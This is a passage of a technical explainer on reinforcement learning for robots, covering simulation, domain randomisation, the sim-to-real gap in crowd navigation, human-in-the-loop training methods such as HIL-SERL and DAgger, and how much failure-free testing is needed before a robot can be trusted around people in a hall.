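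Fast training is valuable because the first policy seldom works well on a real robot. Engineers try it, find an error in the simulator, correct it and train again. Ten rounds take two and a half hours of computing if each lasts 15 minutes, but more than four days if each lasts ten hours. Seo and colleagues show a real robot dancing for over two minutes, but they don't report how often their robots fell, so their results are better evidence of training speed than of reliability.

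The American robot maker Figure claims in its post *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that it simulated years of practice in a few hours. This is plausible, since about 2,900 simulated robots running at real-time speed would together gain a year of experience in three hours. The company also says that ten of its robots walked using the same network, with no individual adjustments. However, it is describing its own product and gives no failure rate.

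Crowd simulators have often been much slower. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, needed about 23 hours on an ordinary processor to train one policy for 10,000 episodes, partly because they updated the simulated people 100 times a second. They trained 27 policies, which comes to almost 26 days of computing. Newer crowd simulators are getting faster, though more speed doesn't make the simulated people more realistic. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) describes one built to run many crowds in parallel.

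### Varying the physics

A simulated robot is never an exact copy of the real one, and a policy can come to depend on the differences. The simulation gap is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and its performance in the real world. For robot bodies, engineers usually reduce this gap by varying the simulated physics during training, a method called domain randomisation.

1. The engineers list the physical quantities that they don't know exactly. For walking, Seo and colleagues varied friction, mass, centre of mass, how strongly the motors respond to an error in a joint's position, and the delay before a command takes effect.
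2. They choose a range for each quantity that should include its true value.
3. The program draws a value from each range for every simulated robot, so the copies have slightly different bodies and floors.
4. During the episode, the program also pushes the robots. Seo and colleagues did this every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version.
5. One policy learns to control all the copies. The program usually hides the drawn values from it, so it has to find actions that work across the whole range.

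If $\xi$ stands for one set of drawn values and $p$ for the ranges they come from, the program looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[G_0 \mid \pi, \xi]\,\big]$$

In words, it maximises the return averaged over all the simulated bodies, where ordinary training would use a single one.

The delay before braking is a simple example. A wheeled robot moving at 1.2 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second needs 0.36 metres to stop. If the simulator has no delay, the robot can learn to start braking half a metre from an obstacle. A real robot whose brakes respond 0.2 seconds late would travel 0.24 metres before it began to slow, so it would need 0.6 metres in total and would hit the obstacle. If training includes delays of up to 0.3 seconds and penalises collisions heavily enough, the robot learns to start braking at least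 0.72 metres away, which is safe with any delay in that range.

This training also makes the robot more cautious. A robot with no delay would now stop 0.36 metres short of the obstacle, and it might miss usable gaps in a crowd. Wide ranges also make the task harder to learn. PPO struggled when Seo and colleagues pushed the robots every 1 to 3 seconds, although their own methods still learned quickly. Because the program maximises an average, a policy can also do badly on a few combinations, such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor.

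Domain randomisation suits physics because engineers know the equations of motion and are unsure only about some of the numbers in them. They can measure the friction of several floors and choose a range that covers them all. The floor also stays the same whatever the robot learns to do.

### Fetching a bowl

Robots have more trouble handling objects than walking, because a grip is harder to simulate accurately than a foot on the floor. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up, guided by cameras on its head and wrist. They used about 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and varied the layout, textures, lighting and camera positions.

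In the first of two training stages, the policy imitated a hand-written controller that could read the bowl's exact position from the simulator. The policy succeeded in 40% of simulated tests with 5,000 recorded examples and in 67% with 50,000, but 150,000 examples brought no further improvement. Rayyan and colleagues attribute the limit to the policy's lack of information about when to stop walking and start reaching. The controller had this information, but the policy had to infer it from camera images and often reached too early.

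In the second stage, the policy learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for fetching the bowl and 0 otherwise. The program made eight attempts from the same starting state and reinforced the actions from the better ones. This is easy in a simulator, but in the hall the team can't put a crowd back where it was. Success in simulation rose to 83%. But when the team started from the policy trained on only 5,000 examples, the same process never raised success above 42%.

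The group then tested several versions on a real robot, without any further training.

| Version | Success in simulation (100 trials) | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then trial and error | 83% | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Imitation only | 67% | 17 of 30 |
| Imitation only, different image-processing network | 42% | 0 of 10 |
| Imitation only, arm commands given as fixed positions instead of changes | 45% | 0 of 10 |

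The best version's success rate appears to drop by ten percentage points between simulation and the real robot, but 30 trials are too few to be sure there is a gap, because a robot with a true success rate of 83% could easily fail eight times in 30. The gap is clearer in the last two rows, where both versions worked in over 40% of simulated tests but never on the real robot. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly and still give little idea of how well they will work on a real robot.

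Even the best version failed more than a quarter of the time at fetching a bowl. A separate controller, trained beforehand, did the balancing and walking, so the new policy only had to choose 15 numbers at each step rather than control 29 joints. The group also trained a version for many kinds of object, which succeeded in 62% of simulated tests and was noticeably less reliable on the real robot. The task didn't include avoiding people.

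### Why people are harder to simulate

The hall robot's body is easier to simulate than a humanoid's because it has wheels, the floor is flat, and it isn't supposed to touch anything. Simulating the people is the difficult part. Gazi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has mostly succeeded where a program could practise extensively in the real setting or in an accurate simulator of it, and that this reliance on practice is a particular problem when the system has to deal with people.

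The team could try domain randomisation on the pedestrians. In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*, Sigal, Lin and Moon (2023) gave each simulated person a random radius between 0.3 and 0.5 metres and a random preferred speed between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second. But all the simulated people still follow the same equations, and no choice of radius or speed will make one stop to film the robot. Engineers randomising friction are unsure of a number in an equation they trust, whereas they have no agreed equation for how people behave.

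People also respond to what the robot does, so a mistake in the model can teach the robot a bad habit. Suppose a robot meets the four people walking side by side from the earlier example and can get through only if both people in the middle step aside. If simulated people always do this, the best policy in simulation is to keep driving. If one real person in ten doesn't notice the robot, at least one of the two fails to move in 19% of such encounters. The robot could not have learned about this problem in the simulator, because driving on never caused a collision there.

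### A planner tested outside its own simulator

Trautman and Patel tested for this problem with SARL, a learned crowd planner that a group at EPFL in Switzerland published in 2019. Its network estimates how much attention the robot should give each person nearby. According to Trautman and Patel, SARL's developers observed no collisions in their own simulator, and SARL outperformed every other planner trained by reinforcement learning at the time.

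SARL was the learned planner in Trautman and Patel's test on recorded pedestrians, described earlier. In 17% of the 10-metre runs it came within 0.21 metres of somebody, which counted as unsafe. Its closest approach to anyone during a run averaged 0.4 metres, compared with 1.1 metres for the people it replaced in the recording. Its paths were slightly shorter than theirs.

SARL had trained with five people in a circle with a 4-metre radius, about half the average density in the recording. Trautman and Patel therefore retrained it in four other simulated settings, none of which helped. After training with 15 people in a 3 by 10 metre corridor, it avoided crowds so strongly that it froze, and its path was over a quarter longer than the removed person's in 71% of runs and nearly 24 times as long in the worst case. After training with five people in the same corridor, it was unsafe in 21% of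 runs.

The 17% overstates how dangerous SARL would be among real people, because the recorded people couldn't react to it. They had made room only for the person who was removed, along the path that person took. If the robot went another way, it met people who carried on as if nobody were there. The two results also measure different things, since a close pass isn't necessarily a collision.

Trautman and Patel's own planner won the comparison, and they chose the recording, the safety threshold and the runs. They left out 112 of the 293 short runs for what they call calibration reasons. Their use of a crowded stretch of the recording was reasonable, because elsewhere most planners could have succeeded by driving straight ahead. They also tested the planners on 61 longer runs, and SARL was unsafe in 25% of them. That figure is hard to interpret, because the results list an average path of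 8.9 metres for SARL and 25.6 metres for the people it replaced.

A version of Trautman and Patel's own planner, which picked the best of 100,000 random guesses about how everyone would move, also had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the recording. That version wasn't trained by trial and error, so the problem isn't limited to learned planners. Trautman and Patel blame simulated people who move aside too readily, which can make any planner look safe.

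### More realistic simulated people

One response is to stop simulated people from giving way to the robot. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), the pedestrians can't see the robot during training, so it can't learn to force them aside. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* does the same with 20 people in a 12 by 12 metre space. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls this "ghost mode" and switches it off for testing, so the simulated people then react to the robot.

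Simulating people who don't see the robot prevents barging but may make the robot give way too readily. If the four people walking side by side never see the robot, it can only learn to get out of their way, and it gets no practice at the cooperation that a dense crowd requires. Shi and colleagues use a mixture, in which some people adapt to the robot and others don't see it. This seems closer to a real hall, but the team has to choose how many of each to include, and it would need to watch people near a robot to find out the real proportions.

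Simulated people who do react can also cause problems. *TASC* (2026) reports that when the number of pedestrians rose from five to ten, success fell from 93.4% to 78.8% and collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% to 17.4%. In most of these collisions, a person walked into a robot they had already seen. Stopping the robot when a collision was half a second away prevented only 6% to 15% of them. Stopping it two seconds ahead raised the collision rate with ten pedestrians to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot.

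Real pedestrians would probably walk round a robot that had stopped in plain view, so these figures may be too pessimistic. *TASC* attributes the collision rate partly to how weakly its simulated people give way. Clumsy simulated people can make a sensible precaution look harmful, while people who give way too easily make a robot look safer than it is.

Sigal and colleagues tried training three learned planners in simulation with more variety. The simulated pedestrians followed either ORCA alone or a mixture of ORCA and the social force model. They also tried changing the layout halfway through training, from a circle that everyone crosses to a square where some people stand still. They then tested the planners in larger or denser crowds, using 200 episodes for each result. The table shows two of the three planners.

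| Training | SARL: success | SARL: collision | CADRL: success | CADRL: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA people, one layout | 83% | 17% | 73% | 16% |
| Mixed people, one layout | 84% | 15% | 73% | 12% |
| ORCA people, two layouts | 80% | 7% | 77% | 21% |
| Mixed people, two layouts | 95% | 4% | 74% | 24% |

Mixing the pedestrians alone made almost no difference for SARL, but the combination cut its collisions to about a quarter. After the same training, CADRL collided more often and the third planner, LSTM-RL, succeeded less often. Sigal and colleagues suggest that only SARL's network could use the extra variety. The tests used the same two pedestrian models as the training, so they don't show how SARL would perform with a kind of behaviour it hadn't been trained on.

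Van Der Meer and colleagues tested that more directly by training on one pedestrian model and testing on others. They used ORCA, the social force model and a third model, which adds the direction a person is facing and so limits sideways and backward steps. They trained three planners, SARL, CADRL and LSTM-RL, with simulated pedestrians who couldn't see the robot, then tested them with pedestrians who could, in crowds of 5 to 25. SARL succeeded in nearly 100% of tests whichever model the pedestrians followed. Every failure by any of the three planners was due to running out of time rather than a collision.

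This is much better than the 17% collision rate that Sigal and colleagues found for SARL after standard training. The difference may come from the simulated people, who in Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests were all the same size, had the same top speed and could avoid the robot. All three models are simple sets of equations for walking to a goal without bumping into anyone, so a policy that works with all of them may still fail around people who behave differently.

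Van Der Meer and colleagues also found that the model used in training affected the robot's behaviour more than the model used in testing. The reward was the same each time, but policies trained with the social force model kept further from people and moved more smoothly. Those trained with the third model took shorter, faster routes, and those trained with ORCA accelerated more sharply and stayed closer to people in dense crowds. A team that chooses its reward carefully can therefore still change how the robot behaves around people by accident when it chooses a simulator.

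### Trials among real people

Recent trials with real crowds are encouraging but small. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that crossed a crowded science museum 20 times during a holiday, often with about ten people to get around. The robot used its policy from the simulator unchanged. The researchers observed no significant problems such as collisions or freezing.

The robot had help, though. Its learned policy only chose a point to follow, and a hand-written controller steered towards that point at no more than 1 metre per second. A supervisor walked with the robot, which planned its path as if the two of them were one large object. Visitors may well have given the robot more room because a person was beside it. Twenty crossings are also too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

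*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) shows a simulator-trained robot reaching its goal in an exhibition venue without a collision while people crossed its path. The paper presents this run as a check that the system works with real sensors. According to the paper, the run doesn't establish that the method is better than others, and larger field studies are still needed.

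The MIT vehicle made ten crossings without help in 2017, and HiCrowd's robot made 20 in 2026. Simulated practice has grown far more than real testing over the same period, although real testing is not especially slow. About 300 crossings without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one crossing in a hundred ends in a collision. At 42 seconds each, the 300 crossings would take three and a half hours of driving, plus the trips back to the start.

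For the hall, the team could train with several pedestrian models, include some people who ignore the robot, and keep one model back for testing. Only a policy that passes this test is ready for a supervised trial, which will then reveal mistakes in the simulator. If the robot brakes late, the team can measure the delay and correct the simulator the same day. If children keep running up to the robot and stopping in front of it, somebody has to work out when they do this and model it before the robot can practise for it in simulation.

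## Training on the real robot with human help

If the robot practises in the hall itself, nobody has to model the children, and there is no simulation gap because the brakes, floor and people are all real. But every attempt takes real time and involves real people, so millions of attempts would take too long. Teams that train physical robots therefore have a person show the robot the task, correct it while it practises, or do both.

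### What a real attempt costs

After each attempt on a real robot, a person or a scripted motion has to put everything back in place, which a simulator does instantly. If a robot arm takes 5 seconds to push a memory card into its slot and 10 seconds to get ready for the next attempt, it makes 480 attempts in two hours and spends two thirds of that time resetting.

Somebody also has to watch the robot, because an exploring arm can jam a part or damage itself. Even harmless attempts wear out motors and grippers. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots for jobs such as folding towels and juicing oranges. They call trial and error on the real robot the most resource-intensive stage of their training, because of the tuning, resets and approvals it requires, and say that resets are still a bottleneck.

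The robot also needs a way to detect whether it has succeeded. A simulator records the position of every object, but a real robot has only its sensors. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms for assembly and similar tasks. For each task, they trained a network to recognise success from camera images, typically using 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. An operator could collect these in about five minutes, and the network was usually more than 95% accurate.

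That may not be accurate enough early in training. Suppose the robot succeeds in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts and the detector misjudges 5% of attempts. It will then mistake about 50 failures for successes and correctly identify 9 or 10 successes, so most of the robot's rewards will be for failures. Luo, Xu and colleagues collected extra examples where needed to correct such mistakes.

The robot arms in HIL-SERL could safely try random actions because a low-level controller limited them during contact, but a robot trying random actions in the hall could drive into somebody's legs.

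### Using each attempt more than once

PPO discards its records after each round of updates, which is too wasteful for a team with one robot. Off-policy learning lets the team keep them, because it can learn from actions that a person or an older version of the policy chose.

It works by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its present policy. Each stored record contains a state, the action taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The program moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

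$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action that the present policy would choose in $s'$. The record shows what happened after the action, and this remains useful whoever chose the action. Only the estimate of what comes next has to be kept up to date.

Suppose a stored record shows the robot passing a person on the right and reaching open floor, with no reward at that step. Early in training, the robot seldom gets from open floor to its goal, so $Q$ there is 0.30. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for passing on the right is also about 0.30. A week later, the robot can reliably reach its goal from open floor, and $Q$ there has risen to 0.66. The same record now gives a target of 0.65, so the robot raises its estimate of passing on the right without repeating the manoeuvre.

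HIL-SERL also uses its human data heavily, drawing half of every training batch from recorded human actions and half from the robot's own practice. If there are 20 human episodes and 1,000 robot episodes of similar length, each human action appears in training 50 times as often as each robot action.

Reusing old data can make training unstable. The target depends on an estimate for $a'$, an action that may never have been tried in that state. If the estimate is too high, the policy will shift towards that action and the error will spread to the estimates for earlier states. In *RM-RL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that a mismatch between stored data and the current policy often destabilises learning. To avoid this, their program groups attempts that began in nearly the same position, uses the best action in each group as the correct answer for all of them, and trains on those answers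 repeatedly. This suits their task of placing a laboratory plate on a shelf, where the robot can start from the same position many times.

Old records from the hall can also be out of date, because they show how people reacted to the robot when it was new. If students get used to it during the term and stop making room, the records from the first week will make narrow gaps look safer than they are.

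### Copying a person and drifting off course

The simplest way to use human help is imitation. A person steers the robot through the task repeatedly, and a network learns to reproduce the person's action for each observation. This is supervised learning, so it needs no reward or exploration.

A robot that learns by copying a good driver has no example to follow when a small steering error takes it to within 10 centimetres of a wall, because the driver never lets it get that close. The same weakness held back the imitating planners in the nuPlan driving tests.

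Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the robot chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator visited, and that a bad step costs at most 1. Over a task of $T$ steps, the robot's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because the robot has $T$ chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ bad steps out of 100.

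This is an upper limit, but a robot that never recovers from its first mistake comes within about a factor of two of it. Such a robot goes wrong in 9.5% of attempts and averages 4.9 bad steps per attempt. A full crossing takes 420 decisions, which is 4.2 times as long, and averages 77 bad steps, almost 16 times as many.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot drives, a person says what they would have done in the situations it got into, and the program adds these answers to the training data and trains again. After several rounds, the data show how to recover from the robot's own typical mistakes. The limit on the extra cost becomes roughly

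$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator's behaviour follows it. If a mistake spoils only one step, the main term for 100 steps is 0.1. If it takes five steps to recover, it is 0.5.

The improvement therefore depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A robot that drifts towards a wall loses a second or two, so $u$ is small. Good driving afterwards can't undo knocking somebody over. The error rate $\varepsilon$ also means different things in the two formulas. With corrections, it includes mistakes in the awkward situations that the robot gets itself into, where a rate of 0.001 may be much harder to reach.

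People find it hard to say what they would have done with a joystick they weren't holding, so a later version of DAgger, called HG-DAgger, lets a person take over the controls when the robot is doing badly. Luo, Xu and colleagues used HG-DAgger as their main comparison for HIL-SERL, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. For two fast tasks where corrections were impractical, they used plain imitation as the comparison instead. Across all the tasks, these imitation methods succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. Extra demonstrations didn't always help. In the task of flipping an object in a pan, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

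### Inferring a reward from pedestrians

A team can also use recordings of people to work out what they are trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward that would explain their behaviour. In the hall, people's paths may reveal trade-offs they can't state.

Kretzschmar, Spies, Sprunk and Burgard (2016) applied this to pedestrians. They described each possible set of paths by features such as travel time, acceleration and distance from other people, and assumed that people usually, but not always, choose paths with a low total cost:

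$$p(x) \propto e^{-\theta^{\top} f(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the set of paths that everyone takes, $f(x)$ lists its features and $\theta$ gives the weight of each feature. The program starts with a guess for the weights and compares the features of its predicted paths with those of the recorded ones. If the predicted walkers pass closer to each other than the real ones did, it increases the penalty for passing close. It repeats this until the average features match. The model covers everyone's paths together, so it can represent people making room for each other, and it treats passing on the left and passing on the right as separate choices.

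A simplified example shows how people's paths can reveal a trade-off between politeness and time. Suppose people can pass someone closely or take a wider route. When the wider route takes 0.4 seconds longer, 80% choose it. When it takes one second longer, only half do. In the second case the two routes must have the same cost, so the team can infer the value of politeness from people's choices instead of inventing it: the extra space is worth one second of walking. In the first case, the odds of four to one mean that the costs differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which fixes the cost of time at about 2.3 per second.

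The recordings of people couldn't show how large the collision penalty should be, because people hardly ever collide. A moderate penalty would fit the recordings about as well as an enormous one. More generally, many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every path equally good, and adding the shaping bonuses described by Ng, Harada and Russell to a reward doesn't change which paths are best.

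The designers also have to choose the features. If they leave out whether two people are walking together, the program can't learn that others avoid walking between them. Recordings of people also show only how much room they give each other, and someone who doesn't mind a stranger passing half a metre away may well mind a 40-kilogram robot doing the same.

### Demonstrations first, then trial and error

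Most recent projects start with human demonstrations and then let the robot improve by trial and error. The demonstrations get the robot past the stage where it never succeeds, and the reward then lets it become better than the person who demonstrated the task.

In HIL-SERL, an operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations before the robot begins to practise. When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the operator takes over with a hand controller for a few steps. The program stores the operator's actions with the demonstrations and learns off-policy from all the data. It receives a positive reward only for success. Operators intervene often at first and hardly at all by the end of training.

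The people helping also have to intervene in the right way. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task. Success then follows situations that the robot could not have handled alone, so the program rates those situations too highly.

Both kinds of help mattered in the tests. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object in the pan, but it inserted a memory card only 48% of the time and never managed to fit a car dashboard panel. The full system succeeded every time at all three. It was also faster than robots trained by imitation, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6, because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner the robot earns it, while imitation only copies the person's pace.

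RL-100 adds a stage between imitation and live learning. The robot runs its current policy many times, the program improves the policy from the stored recordings, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes a separate check. The robot starts learning live only after several rounds of this. For most tasks, a person pressed a key when the robot succeeded.

Training can also start from a much larger model. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The robot then practised each new task while a person labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes corrected the robot. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success.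 If an action reduced the predicted number of steps by more than a set amount, the program labelled it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The model trained on both kinds of action with their labels. In use, it received the label "positive" so that it would produce the better kind.

This lets the model learn from failed attempts without copying them. The program always labelled human corrections as positive, which assumes the person was right. But Amin and colleagues write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as speed, so they see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and help with exploration.

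Two projects from 2026 try to reduce human help. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a policy can settle on one way of acting too early. Its program estimates how much each record would reduce the policy's randomness, and ignores records with an extreme effect or almost none. Most of the ignored records came from human corrections, so much of the operators' work had contributed little or even done harm.

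*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) presents SigEnt-SAC, a method that needs one demonstration per task. Many off-policy methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus for acting randomly. When a policy is fairly certain, this bonus can turn negative and make familiar actions look worse than untried ones. SigEnt-SAC keeps the bonus positive and within fixed limits. It also pulls the policy back towards the demonstration, but only when the policy has moved far from it, so the robot can still find small improvements.

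The table compares what each method required and achieved. The earlier figure is for imitation, except for E2HiL, where it is for HIL-SERL.

| Method | Human data at the start | Practice on the real robot | Success | Human help during practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20–30 demonstrations per task | 1 to 2.5 hours per task, 6 for the hardest | 49.7% → 100% | Frequent corrections, falling to none |
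| RL-100 | About 115 demonstrations per task | About 12 hours per task | 67.8% → 100% | A person marks success |
| Physical Intelligence's model | Tens of thousands of hours over many tasks | One or more rounds per task | Failures roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks | Success labels, some corrections |
| E2HiL | Demonstrations | Tens of thousands of steps on one simple task | 66.7% → 84.2% | A person controls 50% of steps, down from 59.4% |
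| SigEnt-SAC | 1 demonstration per task | A small number of attempts | 0–20% → 100% | No corrections |

In RL-100, the last gains in success took the most robot time per percentage point. Over all its tasks, learning from stored recordings took 45.3 hours of robot time and raised average success from 67.8% to 91.8%. Live learning then took another 39.5 hours to gain the last 8 percentage points. Those points matter most to anyone who wants to use the robot, but the remaining failures are rare, so the robot has to practise for a long time to encounter them.

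The figure for Physical Intelligence's model leaves out most of the robot time, because it excludes 20,000 hours of demonstrations. Recording them would keep one robot busy for 2.3 years without a break. The company can use the same demonstrations for many tasks, and a team that uses such a model doesn't have to record them again. The trained robot was useful in practice. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and more than doubled the number of tasks it completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs.

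### Different results for the same method

HIL-SERL's perfect scores come from the group that built it. Two other groups had much less success with the method on their own robots. Deng and colleagues measured a 66.7% success rate over six tasks, including toasting bread and wiping a whiteboard. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured between 0% and 16.7% on five tasks. Their own method reached between 91.7% and 100% with the same 20 demonstrations per task, and needed 18 to 63 minutes of practice to get to 90%.

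Both groups were presenting a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of HIL-SERL. Their tasks also differed from the original group's, and the original group had allowed HIL-SERL at least an hour per task. But like these two groups, a team with a new robot in a new building would be using published software on a task the software's designers never tried. Until it has evidence of its own, it should expect results closer to these groups' than to the original group's.

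The number of tests also varies a lot. RL-100's 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials combine results from two versions of its policy on eight tasks, usually with 50 trials per task for each version. SigEnt-SAC's 100% success rate comes from ten trials per task. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested each final policy 60 times, but they report the spread between batches of tests, not between separate training runs, so it doesn't show whether a second training run would work as well.

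Success also fell when conditions changed. Without retraining, RL-100's robot succeeded 90% of the time when it had to pour water instead of nuts, and 80% when there were extra objects in the way of a block it was pushing. With a new container for pouring, it reached only 60% even after one to three hours of further training. These are respectable results for a robot arm, but conditions in a lecture hall change more between lectures than they did in these tests.

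### From the workbench to the hall

Nearly all of these robots stood at a table and handled objects. Wu and colleagues' tests are the closest match to the hall. A four-legged robot and a humanoid learned to weave around boxes using a single camera, and each succeeded in all ten of its trials. They learned on real floors from one demonstration, which is encouraging. But the boxes stayed still unless touched, and the robots could push them aside. A robot that learned to avoid boxes by bumping into them would have to bump into people to learn to avoid them too.

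Resetting the robot is easier in the hall because it can turn round at the far door and cross back, so nobody has to carry it to the start. But the team can't reset the crowd, which rules out methods that compare several attempts from one starting point, such as Chen, Zhou and colleagues' method. The robot has to compare encounters that differ in many ways at once, so it needs more of them to tell a better action from an easier crowd.

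Corrections are harder too, because they have to come early. Suppose the robot and a pedestrian approach each other at 1.2 metres per second each, and the operator needs 0.7 seconds to react. The gap shrinks by 1.7 metres before the robot starts to brake. If the robot slows by 2 metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by another 1.1 metres before it stops. The operator must therefore decide while the pedestrian is still 2.8 metres away, when the robot might still steer clear by itself. A careful operator would interrupt many good passes, and the program would learn that they were mistakes. Live corrections were also impractical for whipping a block out of a tower, and Luo, Xu and colleagues gave up on them for that task.

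An operator who steers half the time, as in E2HiL's training, would also affect what the robot learns about people. In many of the recorded encounters, pedestrians would be reacting to human driving, and perhaps to seeing someone hold a controller.

The number of failures is a more serious obstacle. RL-100 used about 434 live attempts per task, starting from a success rate of 91.8%. If the robot in the hall started at that rate and didn't improve, it would fail in about 36 of 434 crossings. Some of those failures would be harmless, such as stopping for too long, but others would involve contact with people who haven't agreed to take part. Researchers at a workbench, by contrast, know what the robot may do and can keep their hands away. The team could recruit volunteers, but they would watch the robot because they know it is learning, which most students won't do.

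Some of the workbench methods could still help. A person could steer the robot through the hall 115 times, the average number of demonstrations used in RL-100. That would give the team about 80 minutes of driving and 800 close encounters in which real people react to the real robot. Lei and colleagues point out that delays in remote control lead operators to make slow, cautious movements, so the robot would probably learn to be hesitant. The team could correct some of this hesitancy in simulation, using the recordings to make the simulated people more realistic.

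The team could then let the robot drive under supervision during the day and update the policy overnight from recordings. RL-100 and Physical Intelligence's model both made large gains this way. The robot would learn more slowly than if it updated the policy while driving, but the team could test each new version before running it around people.

The reward would still be hard to measure. A camera can check whether a memory card is in its slot, but a crossing can end at the right door with no contact and still be a bad one because somebody had to stop short or felt followed. An observer could press a key for each encounter that looked uncomfortable, but 1,000 crossings would mean about 7,000 judgements, and two observers might not agree on them. One judgement per crossing would be less work, but it wouldn't show which encounter went wrong. The team could also ask people as they leave the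 hall, but would miss anyone who had started using another entrance to avoid the robot.

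## Checking and limiting the learned behaviour

Unlike a hand-written planner, a trained policy has no rules that an engineer could read to find out what the robot does when a child runs at it. The team in the hall therefore has to judge the policy by testing it, and can add a hand-written safety filter to limit the harm from problems the tests miss.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

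$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The short form works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and it is accurate once $n$ is more than about 30.

SA-CADRL had ten runs without an intervention, so the exact formula puts the upper limit on the intervention rate at 26% per run. The true rate may have been far lower, but ten runs are too few to show that.

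The team could count encounters instead of runs. Chen and colleagues counted 10.2 people a minute within two metres of the vehicle. At that rate, ten runs of 50 metres give roughly 70 encounters and an upper limit on the risk of about 4% per encounter. This limit reflects the same evidence as the 26% limit per run, because each run has about seven encounters, and a 4% risk in each adds up to about one in four.

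A robot that makes 200 crossings a day has about 1,400 close encounters. At a failure rate of 4% per encounter, it would fail 56 times a day, and at one in a million, about once in two years. The table shows how much failure-free driving the team would need to rule out different rates.

| Failure rate to rule out, per encounter | Encounters without a failure | Driving time at 10.2 encounters a minute |
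|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75 | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 300 | 29 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4.9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 49 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,900 hours |

The last row amounts to 204 days of non-stop driving over about 21,000 kilometres. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters, or 7,750 hours. If the team retrained the policy because of that failure, the count would start again, because the new policy would have no record.

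Counting near misses gives the team more information per hour of testing than counting collisions. If the robot comes within 0.2 metres of somebody in one encounter out of 50, a few hundred encounters are enough for the team to notice the problem and see whether a change to the policy helped. But to estimate a collision rate from near misses, the team would have to know what share of them end in contact, and it can't learn that from a test with no collisions.

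### When trials are not independent

The formula applies only if every trial has the same chance of failure and the trials are independent. Encounters in a hall often violate both conditions. If people arrive in groups of four and the robot steers round each group as a whole, 70 encounters count as only about 18 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 4% to 15%.

Trials also cover only the conditions in which they take place. If the robot fails on 5% of crossings on open days, when the hall is full of families, and almost never at other times, the team would not learn the open-day failure rate from a thousand crossings in an ordinary week. A better plan is to spread the trials over different days and report the results for quiet and crowded periods separately.

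Assuming independence can also mislead engineers when they estimate the combined reliability of several sensors. AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users* lists a March 2026 crash in which a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly broke the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. According to the company, all three of the robot's sensor systems failed to detect the wall. Light passes through glass, so a glass wall can be hard for both cameras and laser scanners to detect. Such a shared weakness can make a joint failure more likely than the one in a billion that engineers would calculate if each of three systems missed one obstacle in a thousand, independently of the others.

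### Why failures gather in rare situations

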